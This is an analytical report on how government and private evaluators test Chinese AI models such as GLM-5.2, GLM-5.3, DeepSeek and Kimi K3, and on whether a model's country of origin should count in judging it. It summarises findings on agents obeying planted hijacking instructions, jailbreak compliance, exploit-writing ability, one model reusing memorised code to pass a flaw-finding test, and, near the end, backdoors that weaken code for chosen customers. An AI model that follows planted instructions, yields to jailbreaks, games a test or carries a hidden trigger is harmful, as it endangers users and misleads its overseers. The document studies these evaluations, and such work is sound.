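An evaluator with a motive to find faults in a foreign model may still find real ones, just as a car maker that gains from publicising a rival's bad brakes may be right about them. A reader who knows of the motive should look for independent confirmation, but cannot tell from the motive alone whether a particular score is wrong.

National competition also gives American officials reasons to describe Chinese models as both weak and strong. Lutnick wanted to show that American AI dominated, and policymakers had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But on 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release, the White House adviser and AI investor David Sacks called its first place in a coding ranking "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against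 AI regulation* (2026) describes how he used the danger of losing to China to argue for light regulation. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI found the model well behind the best American ones in cyber capability. A critic could call that result an advertisement for American products, and could have called the opposite result an excuse for deregulation, so suspicion about national motives is of little help in judging which result is accurate.

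Biased measurement could show up in several ways. Another evaluator might run the same weights with the same settings and get a much better score. Graders might mark identical answers more harshly when they knew a Chinese model had written them, which an evaluator could check by hiding the models' names. Mistakes might also all favour models from the evaluator's own country. If honest mistakes are independent and equally likely to help either country, the chance that ten in a row would help American models is one in 1,024.

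CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) contains some evidence against this kind of bias. According to the report, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the developer's published scores. It also used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics, without which the model's scores fell by 5–10%. An agency set on making Chinese models look bad could easily have skipped that prompt. In the hijacking tests, CAISI chose the most effective attack for each model separately, rather than testing a model with an attack selected for its success against another. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it.

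CAISI's treatment of safeguards is harder to judge. It switched off the American models' system-level safeguards when measuring capability, to find the most the models could do. It switched them back on for the security and safeguard tests, to match what the public gets. It added no such safeguards to the Chinese models, because people who host the weights themselves would not automatically have them. CAISI disclosed all this, and each choice suits the purpose of its test. But someone who reads the capability and safety scores together may credit the American models with a combination of cyber ability and safety that no ordinary customer can get.

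## The view that measurement can be separated from origin

Some evaluators and scientists think that a tester can measure a model's behaviour the same way no matter who made it, and that governments should decide separately which suppliers to trust. The view is common in the institutes that run the tests and among the Chinese and Western scientists who still work together. Few of them have defended it at length against the other two views, and it appears mostly in how they design tests, what they sign and what they leave to governments.

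### One scale for every model

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is a clear example. AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. It then worked out how many months the open-weight models lagged behind the closed ones, and planned to test Kimi K3 "on this same basis".

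AISI published results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both come from China, but AISI doesn't mention this. It divides models by whether the public can download the weights, because a developer who has released them can no longer monitor every user or withdraw the model. The same reasoning would apply to an American open-weight model.

Evaluators can treat models neutrally without treating them identically. *Best Practice* (2026), from the international network of institutes known as NAAIMES, advises evaluators to score every model's answers by the same criteria. It allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may bring out little of another's ability. AISI did not tune its set-up to the two open-weight models and thinks it probably understated their ability slightly. Both were Chinese, so any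 such error affected only Chinese models. Anyone who suspects a larger error can download GLM-5.2, tune the prompts and try similar tasks.

### What rivals gain from shared measurement

This ability to repeat a test is the main reason to expect agreement between countries that distrust each other. Suppose an American laboratory finds that a model obeys planted instructions in 12 of 100 hijacking attempts. If a Chinese laboratory runs the same attacks on the same weights and counts 15, chance could easily explain the difference. If it counts 40, chance is a very poor explanation, and the laboratories can compare prompts, settings and scoring until they find what differed, without either having to assume the other's good faith.

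The scientists argue more from common danger. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say risk assessment is often an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors risk little by cooperating on it. They reason that misuse in one place can "cause harm anywhere in the world", so each country gains when the others measure the risk well. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

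Bengio and colleagues compare this cooperation to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. The comparison works well for accidents, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, but less well for attacks. A report on a faulty wing flap does not help anyone carry out an attack, whereas a detailed test of hacking ability may contain instructions for hacking.

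The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, began in 2023. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called AI safety a "global public good" and suggested that states treat it as a distinct area for cooperation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also supports independent audits and ways to verify developers' safety claims.

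Their 2026 declaration, signed in London, is about a more immediate threat. The signatories expect people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level hacking capabilities within a year, and think biological misuse will follow soon after (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). They ask governments to recognise a "common threat" and build the capacity to evaluate models. The threat does not depend on conflict between the United States and China, since a criminal with a capable model could shut down a hospital in either country. Biologists have begun to act on similar reasoning through a working group on biological tests with Chinese, European, British and American members (NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks*).

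Some of the signatories work for companies that are in serious dispute. A co-founder of StepFun and a researcher at Anthropic both signed the dialogue's 2025 statement in Shanghai, which called for mandatory safety evaluations and an international body to coordinate standards. Fourteen months later, American agencies named StepFun among the companies they accused of distilling American models. A person can believe that accusation and still agree with StepFun's co-founder about how to test a model for deception. But the signatories speak as scientists, and their signatures do not commit any government.

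Governments have also tried to agree on the evidence. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks with contributions from about 100 experts. He described its aim as a "shared, science-based understanding" of advanced AI in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026).

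Even so, the United States declined to sign it, after backing the first edition a year earlier. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that American officials had commented on drafts. He called the refusal largely symbolic, but added that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The refusal suggests that a factual document can become political even if it makes no recommendations.

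*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September, the month of the American distillation advisory, the US and Chinese governments agreed to continue discussing AI safety. They also considered a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

### Agreeing on the facts without agreeing on trust

Two buyers can accept the same test results and make opposite decisions. Suppose a foreign model would save each of them £60,000 a year, and both accept a test in which 2% of hijacking attempts succeeded. Each expects 1,000 attempts a year, and a successful one costs £500, so hijacking would cost each buyer £10,000 a year. Both think a hidden backdoor would cost them £5 million. One buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 0.1% a year, which adds £5,000 to the expected annual cost, and adopts the model.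 The other puts it at 2%, which adds £100,000, and refuses.

The hijacking test could not settle the buyers' disagreement about the supplier, but it was still useful to both of them. A result of 20% would have added £90,000 to the cost, and the buyer who trusts the supplier would also have refused.

The bodies that hold this view mostly address only the measurement part of such a decision. Bengio and colleagues write that the Singapore Consensus is "not a policy document", and the NAAIMES guide does not cover how to interpret results. Members of the network can therefore use the same method but have very different policies on suppliers.

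Supporters of shared measurement also admit that tests leave much unknown. Bengio and colleagues write that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, and that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower limit on how badly a model might behave. These limits allow the argument that a developer's country is part of the risk, but supporters reject, at least in practice, the idea that it should change the score.

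### Models and tests that outsiders cannot obtain

Rivals can only partly check each other's work because they need consent from the developers of closed models. A sceptic in Beijing can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the kind of test AISI ran on it, but cannot do the same with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the closed models AISI compared it with.

Western researchers also have difficulty getting access. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, says that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. In the Associated Press's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026), the head of a British intelligence service urges developers to open their laboratories to testing.

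Access to the weights does not settle every safety question either. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told Hall that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". An agent that can read one folder is less dangerous than one with the same weights and access to a company's whole network. Two countries could therefore agree completely about a downloaded model and still learn little about the safety of a particular product built on it.

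The tests themselves may be secret. NAAIMES suggests keeping benchmark questions or answers private so that developers cannot train models on them. According to AISI, Canada's institute otherwise favours openness but would withhold material such as biological and cyber test data to prevent misuse. Such secrecy is sensible, but it weakens the case for origin-neutral measurement where that case should be strongest, because evaluators are least willing to show a rival their tests for the dangers that threaten every country.

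Rivals could also use a good test to find and fix weaknesses in their own models. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this by excluding sensitive intellectual property from the areas where they expect cooperation. Rivalry can even be a reason to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials support the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably hopes to learn similar things about the United States.

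### Who decides what counts as harm

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a failure before they can count failures. Critics can object that this choice is political, and that repeating the test in another country only repeats the choice. In its 190-question censorship test, for example, CAISI treated repeating Chinese Communist Party positions as a fault. A Chinese evaluator could agree about what the model wrote but apply China's "socialist core values" rule and treat the repetition as compliant rather than harmful.

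Evaluators could avoid part of this dispute by describing a model's answers without judging them. Both sides could accept that a model gave the Party's account in a quarter of its replies, and leave readers to decide whether this was a defect. But evaluators would still have to choose the questions, and Hartford's complaint that CAISI did not test American models for American bias is about that choice. Scoring every model with the same answer key does not address his complaint, because questions about Taiwan and Tiananmen cannot reveal an American slant on the Iraq war.

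Chinese and Western experts have mostly left censorship and political slant out of what they agree on. Bengio and colleagues sort their research priorities into seven policy areas, including cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and loss of control over AI, but none is about censorship or political slant. The NAAIMES guide, which China did not help write, mostly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how a model tends to respond, such as censorship tests. The agreement is valuable, but it covers less than CAISI's reports on Chinese models do.

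Politics can affect priorities even when everyone agrees that something is harmful. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before a 2026 international meeting on AI, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries acquire skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first.

AISI's division between open-weight and closed models is also a division by country, although AISI doesn't mention nationality. The open-weight models in its study are Chinese and the closed ones are American, so its warning about open weights is in practice mostly a warning about Chinese products. AISI treats the gap between open-weight and closed models as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare. Chinese defenders benefit much less from that time because the American companies don't sell to them.

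The objection is weaker against tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons or break into power stations. A government may want such abilities for its own agencies, but it has little reason to want criminals to have them. Shared measurement is therefore most likely to work in these areas, if rivals can find a way to repeat the tests without revealing dangerous details.

### The questions of fact

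People who hold the three views would expect different answers to several questions that evidence can at least partly settle:

| Question | Origin is part of the risk | Evaluations serve competition | Measurement can be separated from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators elsewhere find the weaknesses that CAISI reports in Chinese models? | Probably, but a good result would offer little reassurance | Less often, or they find similar weaknesses in comparable American models | Yes, if the weaknesses are real and the methods match |
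| Can testing rule out behaviour that someone hid on purpose? | No, so the developer's country still matters | No, and this applies to American models too | Not yet, which limits what a pass can prove about any model |
| Are evaluators independent, and do they publish bad results about domestic and foreign models alike? | Perhaps not, but the risk from the supplier remains | No | They can, with the right rules |
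| Do governments and buyers act on test results? | Origin should decide for critical systems | Mainly when the results suit them | Yes, at least for weaknesses that a test can measure |

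## Whether the reported weaknesses of Chinese models hold up across evaluators

Other evaluators have confirmed most of what CAISI reported about Chinese models' capabilities, and several have found the same weak safeguards against misuse. Far fewer have checked its findings on agent hijacking and political slant. CAISI's own hijacking results also vary, since one Chinese model it tested in 2026 seemed to resist hijacking much better than those it tested in 2025.

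### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

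The differences in security were much larger. R1-0528 resisted attacks better than DeepSeek's other models, but when CAISI used a common jailbreak, it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents running on leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

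A ratio of 12 can mean very different levels of danger. DeepSeek's agents would have obeyed 12% of planted instructions if the American agents obeyed 1%, and 60% if the American agents obeyed 5%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know the rates as well as the ratio in NIST's summary.

In December 2025, CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model was behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software engineering, but it scored 93% on one mathematics test, higher than any of the American models. CAISI also measured how often the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and found that it did about 26% of the time in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the slant. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation and warned readers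 not to compare the scores in the two reports.

### The ability scale

For its 2026 evaluations, CAISI combined each model's results into a single ability score. It adapted the method, item response theory, from school testing, where it allows examiners to estimate how able the pupils are and how hard the questions are at the same time. Here the models are the pupils and the benchmark tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

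p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities (θ) and task difficulties (δ) that best fit the recorded successes and failures. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given increase in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of d points multiplies them by 10^(d/400).

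A 200-point gap multiplies the stronger model's odds of solving a task by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If the weaker model solves a task 50% of the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 3.2 to 1, or about 76%. On a harder task that the weaker model solves 10% of the time, the stronger one would succeed about 26% of the time.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale in April 2026 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, almost exactly the gap in the example. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which is 460 points above V4 Pro. That gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, but its margin of error overlaps with V4 Pro's, so the two may be equally able.

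The eight-month lag that CAISI gave V4 Pro comes from the release date of GPT-5, an American model of similar ability.

V4 Pro was close to the leading American models in mathematics but far behind them in hacking and abstract reasoning, so its overall lag depends on how much each subject counts. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, but it tested V4 Pro on three mathematics benchmarks and only one each in hacking and abstract reasoning. If CAISI applied the weights to the nine benchmarks it ran on V4 Pro, the three on which V4 Pro did worst against American models made up half of its score. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally would probably have shortened the lag. Neither weighting is wrong, so "about eight months" is best read as a rough figure.

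### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". After the public hijacking attacks all failed, CAISI used an automated system that generates new attacks until one succeeds. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other Chinese models but not as long as the American ones. The automated test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so it is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks.

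GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks usually made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it that did not mention a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

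Thirty requests is a small sample. A model that would comply with 10% of such requests still has about a 4% chance of refusing all 30. CAISI also used different requests in 2025, so GLM-5.2's result is not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 94%. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that whatever made DeepSeek's models so easy to jailbreak in 2025 was not common to all Chinese developers.

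CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together later in July. On the simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. In a separate test of exploit writing, NIST reported that the best American models gained full control of the target program on about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. The agencies called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark.

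### What other evaluators found

GLM-5.2 was also comparable to Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On the simulated network, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models it had tested internally in 2025.

Irregular, a private company that tests AI models for security risks, reached a similar conclusion with different tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) placed the model in the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it was less reliable. GLM-5.2 was good at short technical problems but solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, usually getting through the first stage or two and then failing to build on them. UK AISI saw a similar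 pattern on the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. All three evaluators roughly agree on how capable the model was, and Irregular and UK AISI also agree on where it fell short.

UK AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind overall. These figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. V4 Pro did worse on UK AISI's test of longer attacks, scoring below Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and was not among the leaders in hacking even when it was new.

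Some results from outside CAISI were more favorable to the Chinese models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported, citing tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent. CAISI found it clearly behind both in hacking. In software engineering, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private test. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that FrontierSWE, an outside ranking, put GLM-5.2 fifth and its successor, GLM-5.3, second. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the disagreement over software engineering because only CAISI can run PortBench.

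### One benchmark, several testers

Results from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, are the closest thing to a replication across countries. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model has to write the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark's software runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves, so a model gets no credit for a plausible description of an attack.

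CAISI, UK AISI, Z.ai and Japan's AI Safety Institute have all published ExploitBench results for Z.ai's models. The table gives the scores as percentages of the maximum. The Japanese figures come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news report on the institute's tests.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 21% | 38% | About 61%, from the best of three attempts |
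| CAISI with UK AISI | 24% | – | – |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21% | 33% | 52% |
| Z.ai | 24% | – | 54% |

The four scores for GLM-5.2 are within about three percentage points, although Z.ai had an interest in a high score and an American agency might have preferred a low one. For GLM-5.3, CAISI's score is higher than the developer's own. Some of the difference is probably because CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, whereas the Japanese institute allowed only one. An agency that wanted Chinese models to look weak would be unlikely to publish that score, but one that wanted them to look dangerous might.

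Japan's institute nearly underestimated GLM-5.3 by a wide margin because of how it had configured the model. GLM-5.3 scored 4% in the first run, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 17.5%. That made little sense, so staff checked the logs and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that submits an exploit for scoring. They changed three settings, which controlled whether the model's earlier reasoning was sent back to it at each step and whether its reasoning mode was explicitly switched on. GLM-5.3 then scored 52%, and GLM-5.2 rose to 21%. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it does not know which mattered most.

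An evaluator who had stopped after the first run would have reported a very weak model, even without intending to favour America. Such mistakes are a particular risk with foreign models because the evaluator may know less about how the developer meant them to run. The recommended settings CAISI used for GLM-5.2 reduced this risk because one of them preserves the model's reasoning between steps.

The Japanese result also put the Chinese model ahead of an American one. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Four weeks earlier, according to 日本時事新聞, the institute had concluded from GLM-5.2's results that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The institute reused its earlier score for Opus 4.8 instead of rerunning the model with adjusted settings, but CAISI's higher score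 for Opus 4.8 is still well below every credible score for GLM-5.3.

When evaluators use the same public benchmark, its faults can affect all their results, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and a model's training data may have included descriptions of them or their fixes. Irregular found signs of this problem in another test, where it hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models did this too, so the problem does not obviously favour either country.

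Memory is unlikely to account for all of GLM-5.3's improvement. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, which required working through simulated networks. GLM-5.2 had completed none. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. CAISI, Irregular, the Japanese institute and Z.ai all found a large jump from one Chinese model to the next. CAISI concluded in September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

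### Downloaded weights and hosted services

The evidence on safeguards is harder to compare because evaluators tested different products. CAISI compared Chinese model weights, run without a service's filters, with American services that had their filters on. It warned that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might give different results, particularly on security and safeguards.

That comparison suits a buyer who plans to run the weights privately. But it cannot show whether Z.ai trains its models less thoroughly than Anthropic does to refuse harmful requests, because the American results reflect filters as well as training, while the Chinese results reflect only training.

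*Security Stress Test* reports that simple attacks nearly always got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards when FAR.AI tested the model through its official service. So that model's weakness, at least, is not a result of testing the weights alone. UK AISI also met few obstacles. V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, usually ones that involved reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again. Kimi K3 also complied with requests to write exploits when the British and American agencies tested it, before anyone could download it.

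Z.ai says it did more to protect GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, the company said it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. Of these protections, only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

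In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival product and has argued that models this capable need restricted release, so it had reasons to publicise such a finding. The finding is easier to believe because Irregular saw no refusals from GLM-5.3 in its own test scenarios.

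Some of these non-refusals are less alarming than they sound, because defenders also write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a model that refused every such request would be of little use to them. To avoid this ambiguity, CAISI also tested a separate set of openly malicious requests, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. The weakness that evaluators agree on is therefore that recent Chinese models will write attack code for someone who does not reveal a bad purpose. This is narrower than a general willingness to help criminals, although criminals have no reason to reveal their purpose.

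### Origin or openness

In CAISI's July 2026 safeguard tests, the Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's model) were all open-weight, while the American models (three versions of Opus and GPT-5.5) were all closed. Any difference between the two groups could come from the developer's country, the form of release, or both.

Suppose the Chinese open-weight models comply with 40% of harmful requests and the American closed ones with 10%. If an American open-weight model complied with 38%, that would suggest openness accounts for almost all of the difference, while 12% would suggest it accounts for hardly any. Without testing such a model, the evaluator can't tell these cases apart, however many Chinese models it adds.

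CAISI's 2025 evaluations included an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI later published side-by-side scores on eight benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of them, losing only the two hacking tests, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat it on seven. The "American lead" in those reports was therefore a lead for closed models, since the Chinese models were mostly ahead among open-weight ones.

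The little evidence available on safeguards points the other way. Ticong reports that when CAISI used public jailbreaks, American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek's complied with 95% to 100%. If the American range includes gpt-oss, an American developer had released an open-weight model that resisted public jailbreaks about as well as closed models did, so openness alone cannot explain DeepSeek's result. Hartford takes a contrary view of gpt-oss but gives no comparable measurement.

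GLM-5.2 is Chinese and open-weight, like DeepSeek's models, yet public jailbreaks and hijacking attacks had little success against it. The individual developer's choices therefore explain vulnerability to these attacks better than country or openness does. However, no such choice stops a user from retraining the weights to remove refusals, and CAISI notes that its scores measure only resistance to prompts.

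The 2026 safeguard tests could easily have included an American open-weight model, and the results would have been relevant to buyers. According to CAISI, Kimi K2 Thinking was downloaded less than 5% as often as the American model gpt-oss in their respective first months. So far more people were exposed to any weakness in gpt-oss.

### Cost

Claims about cost depend almost entirely on the reference model. For hacking tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, UK AISI estimated that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. In CAISI's filtered comparison with GPT-5.4 mini, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

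Both comparisons are reasonable. A buyer can use the British one to estimate the savings from replacing an expensive American model with a Chinese one, and the American one to judge whether a cheap American model would work instead. The British figures use advertised prices, and AISI notes that real costs may vary because it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

A low price per token can also be misleading, because some models use many more tokens to do the same job. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 used an average of about 11 million tokens to reach the first level of attack, more than Opus 4.8, but cost about half as much ($3.70 compared with $7.26).

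### Chinese evaluations of both countries' models

Evaluators in China could provide the most convincing check, because they have no reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models. The 2025 risk analysis by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI covered both countries' models, but it came out before Z.ai and Moonshot AI released the models that CAISI tested in 2026, so it cannot be used to check the findings about them.

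Z.ai's ExploitBench scores are Chinese evidence of a sort, and they match the foreign results well. But companies like to publish scores that make their models look capable, and Z.ai was presenting GLM-5.3 as a tool for cyber defence. Companies have much less reason to publish how often an attacker can hijack their models. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results on safeguards or agent security for GLM-5.2.

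### Where the results agree and differ

| Reported finding | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2's hacking ability is close to that of Opus 4.6 | CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular | They agree, though Irregular found GLM-5.2 less reliable |
| GLM-5.2 fails in long attacks | UK AISI, Irregular | They agree |
| GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 | CAISI, Japan's institute, Irregular, Z.ai | They agree |
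| GLM-5.2 is well behind in software engineering | CAISI, Z.ai, FrontierSWE | CAISI's private test gives a worse result than the others |
| DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak | CAISI, FAR.AI | They agree, but they tested different DeepSeek models |
| GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak | Anthropic, Irregular | They agree, although Z.ai says it added protections |
| DeepSeek's models are easy to hijack | CAISI | No second evaluator |
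| Chinese models repeat Party positions, mostly in Chinese | CAISI | No second evaluator |
| Chinese models are cheaper | CAISI, UK AISI | The answer depends on the reference model |

Evaluators agree most on hacking ability, which several of them have tested and for which one good benchmark is public. All the government evaluators in the table are from countries allied with the United States, and UK AISI and CAISI ran the Kimi K3 tests together, so their findings are not fully independent. This lack of independence matters less where Z.ai's own figures match theirs.

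Buyers most need a second opinion on hijacking. CAISI's hijacking test, HijackEval, is private, as are its sets of harmful hacking and biology requests. The claim that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as easy to hijack therefore depends on one American agency's account. The claim about political slant similarly depends on CAISI's account, and CAISI left censorship out of its later reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

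### What would settle the rest

A few more tests would answer most of the open questions. CAISI could run HijackEval and its safeguard tests on gpt-oss or a newer American open-weight model, alongside Chinese models of similar ability. If the American model failed as often as the Chinese ones, warnings on this point should refer to open-weight models instead of Chinese models. If it did much better, the difference would have to come from how the developers trained the models, and comparing several developers from each country would show whether nationality played a part.

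CAISI could also separate the effects of training from those of filters by running the safeguard tests on the unfiltered versions of Opus and GPT that it used to measure capability. This would compare them with the downloaded Chinese weights without filters on either side. Testing GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service would then allow a comparison with whatever filters each developer provides.

For hijacking, CAISI could lend HijackEval to the Japanese or British institute, which would run it on the same weights without publishing the questions. A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to get the same access, but it could write its own hijacking test and run it on DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, all of which it can download. The percentages would differ, but the two tests would only need to rank the models in the same order. If they did not, the first step would be to check the logs, as it was in Japan.

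To test for political slant, a second evaluator would need to ask about subjects sensitive in Washington as well as in Beijing. It would also need to ask in several languages, since Kimi K2 Thinking's slant appeared mainly in Chinese.

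## Whether testing can rule out deliberately hidden behaviour

An evaluator can find hidden behaviour only if a test happens to trigger it. Several companies have reported that some Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers, but none has shown that anyone intended this. A clean result can't rule out a backdoor, whatever country the model comes from, so testing can't completely clear a supplier that a buyer already distrusts.

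### Flaws, slants and backdoors

If a model writes a web application that lets any logged-in user read everyone else's private messages, the flaw may be an ordinary one. AI models still often write code that fails security checks, although Claude and GPT-6 do best (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*). SecurityBrief UK describes cases in which models specified the right protection in their planning notes and then wrote a vulnerable program anyway. This can happen without sabotage, though someone who saw a Chinese model do it might suspect sabotage.

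The model may instead be biased. If its developer trained it on censored text or to follow China's content rules, it may have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, and this may make the code it writes for them worse, even if nobody intended this. The remaining possibility is a backdoor, meaning that someone deliberately made the model write weak code under particular conditions.

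The application would look the same whether the cause was an ordinary flaw, a slant or a backdoor. Testers can learn more by requesting the application many times and changing only the customer. An ordinary flaw should appear about equally often for everyone, while a slant or a backdoor should appear more often for some customers. Irrelevant wording can also affect a model's code, so careful testers include harmless customers such as a football fan club. But this method can't distinguish a slant against Hong Kong's democrats from a backdoor aimed at them, because both would make the code worse for the same people.

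### Three studies of code by customer

Three companies have published tests of this kind. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is about DeepSeek-R1. Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (June 2026) compares four Chinese models with an American one. Luria's *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (2026) describes an October study by Hirundo, a company that alters models to remove unwanted behaviour.

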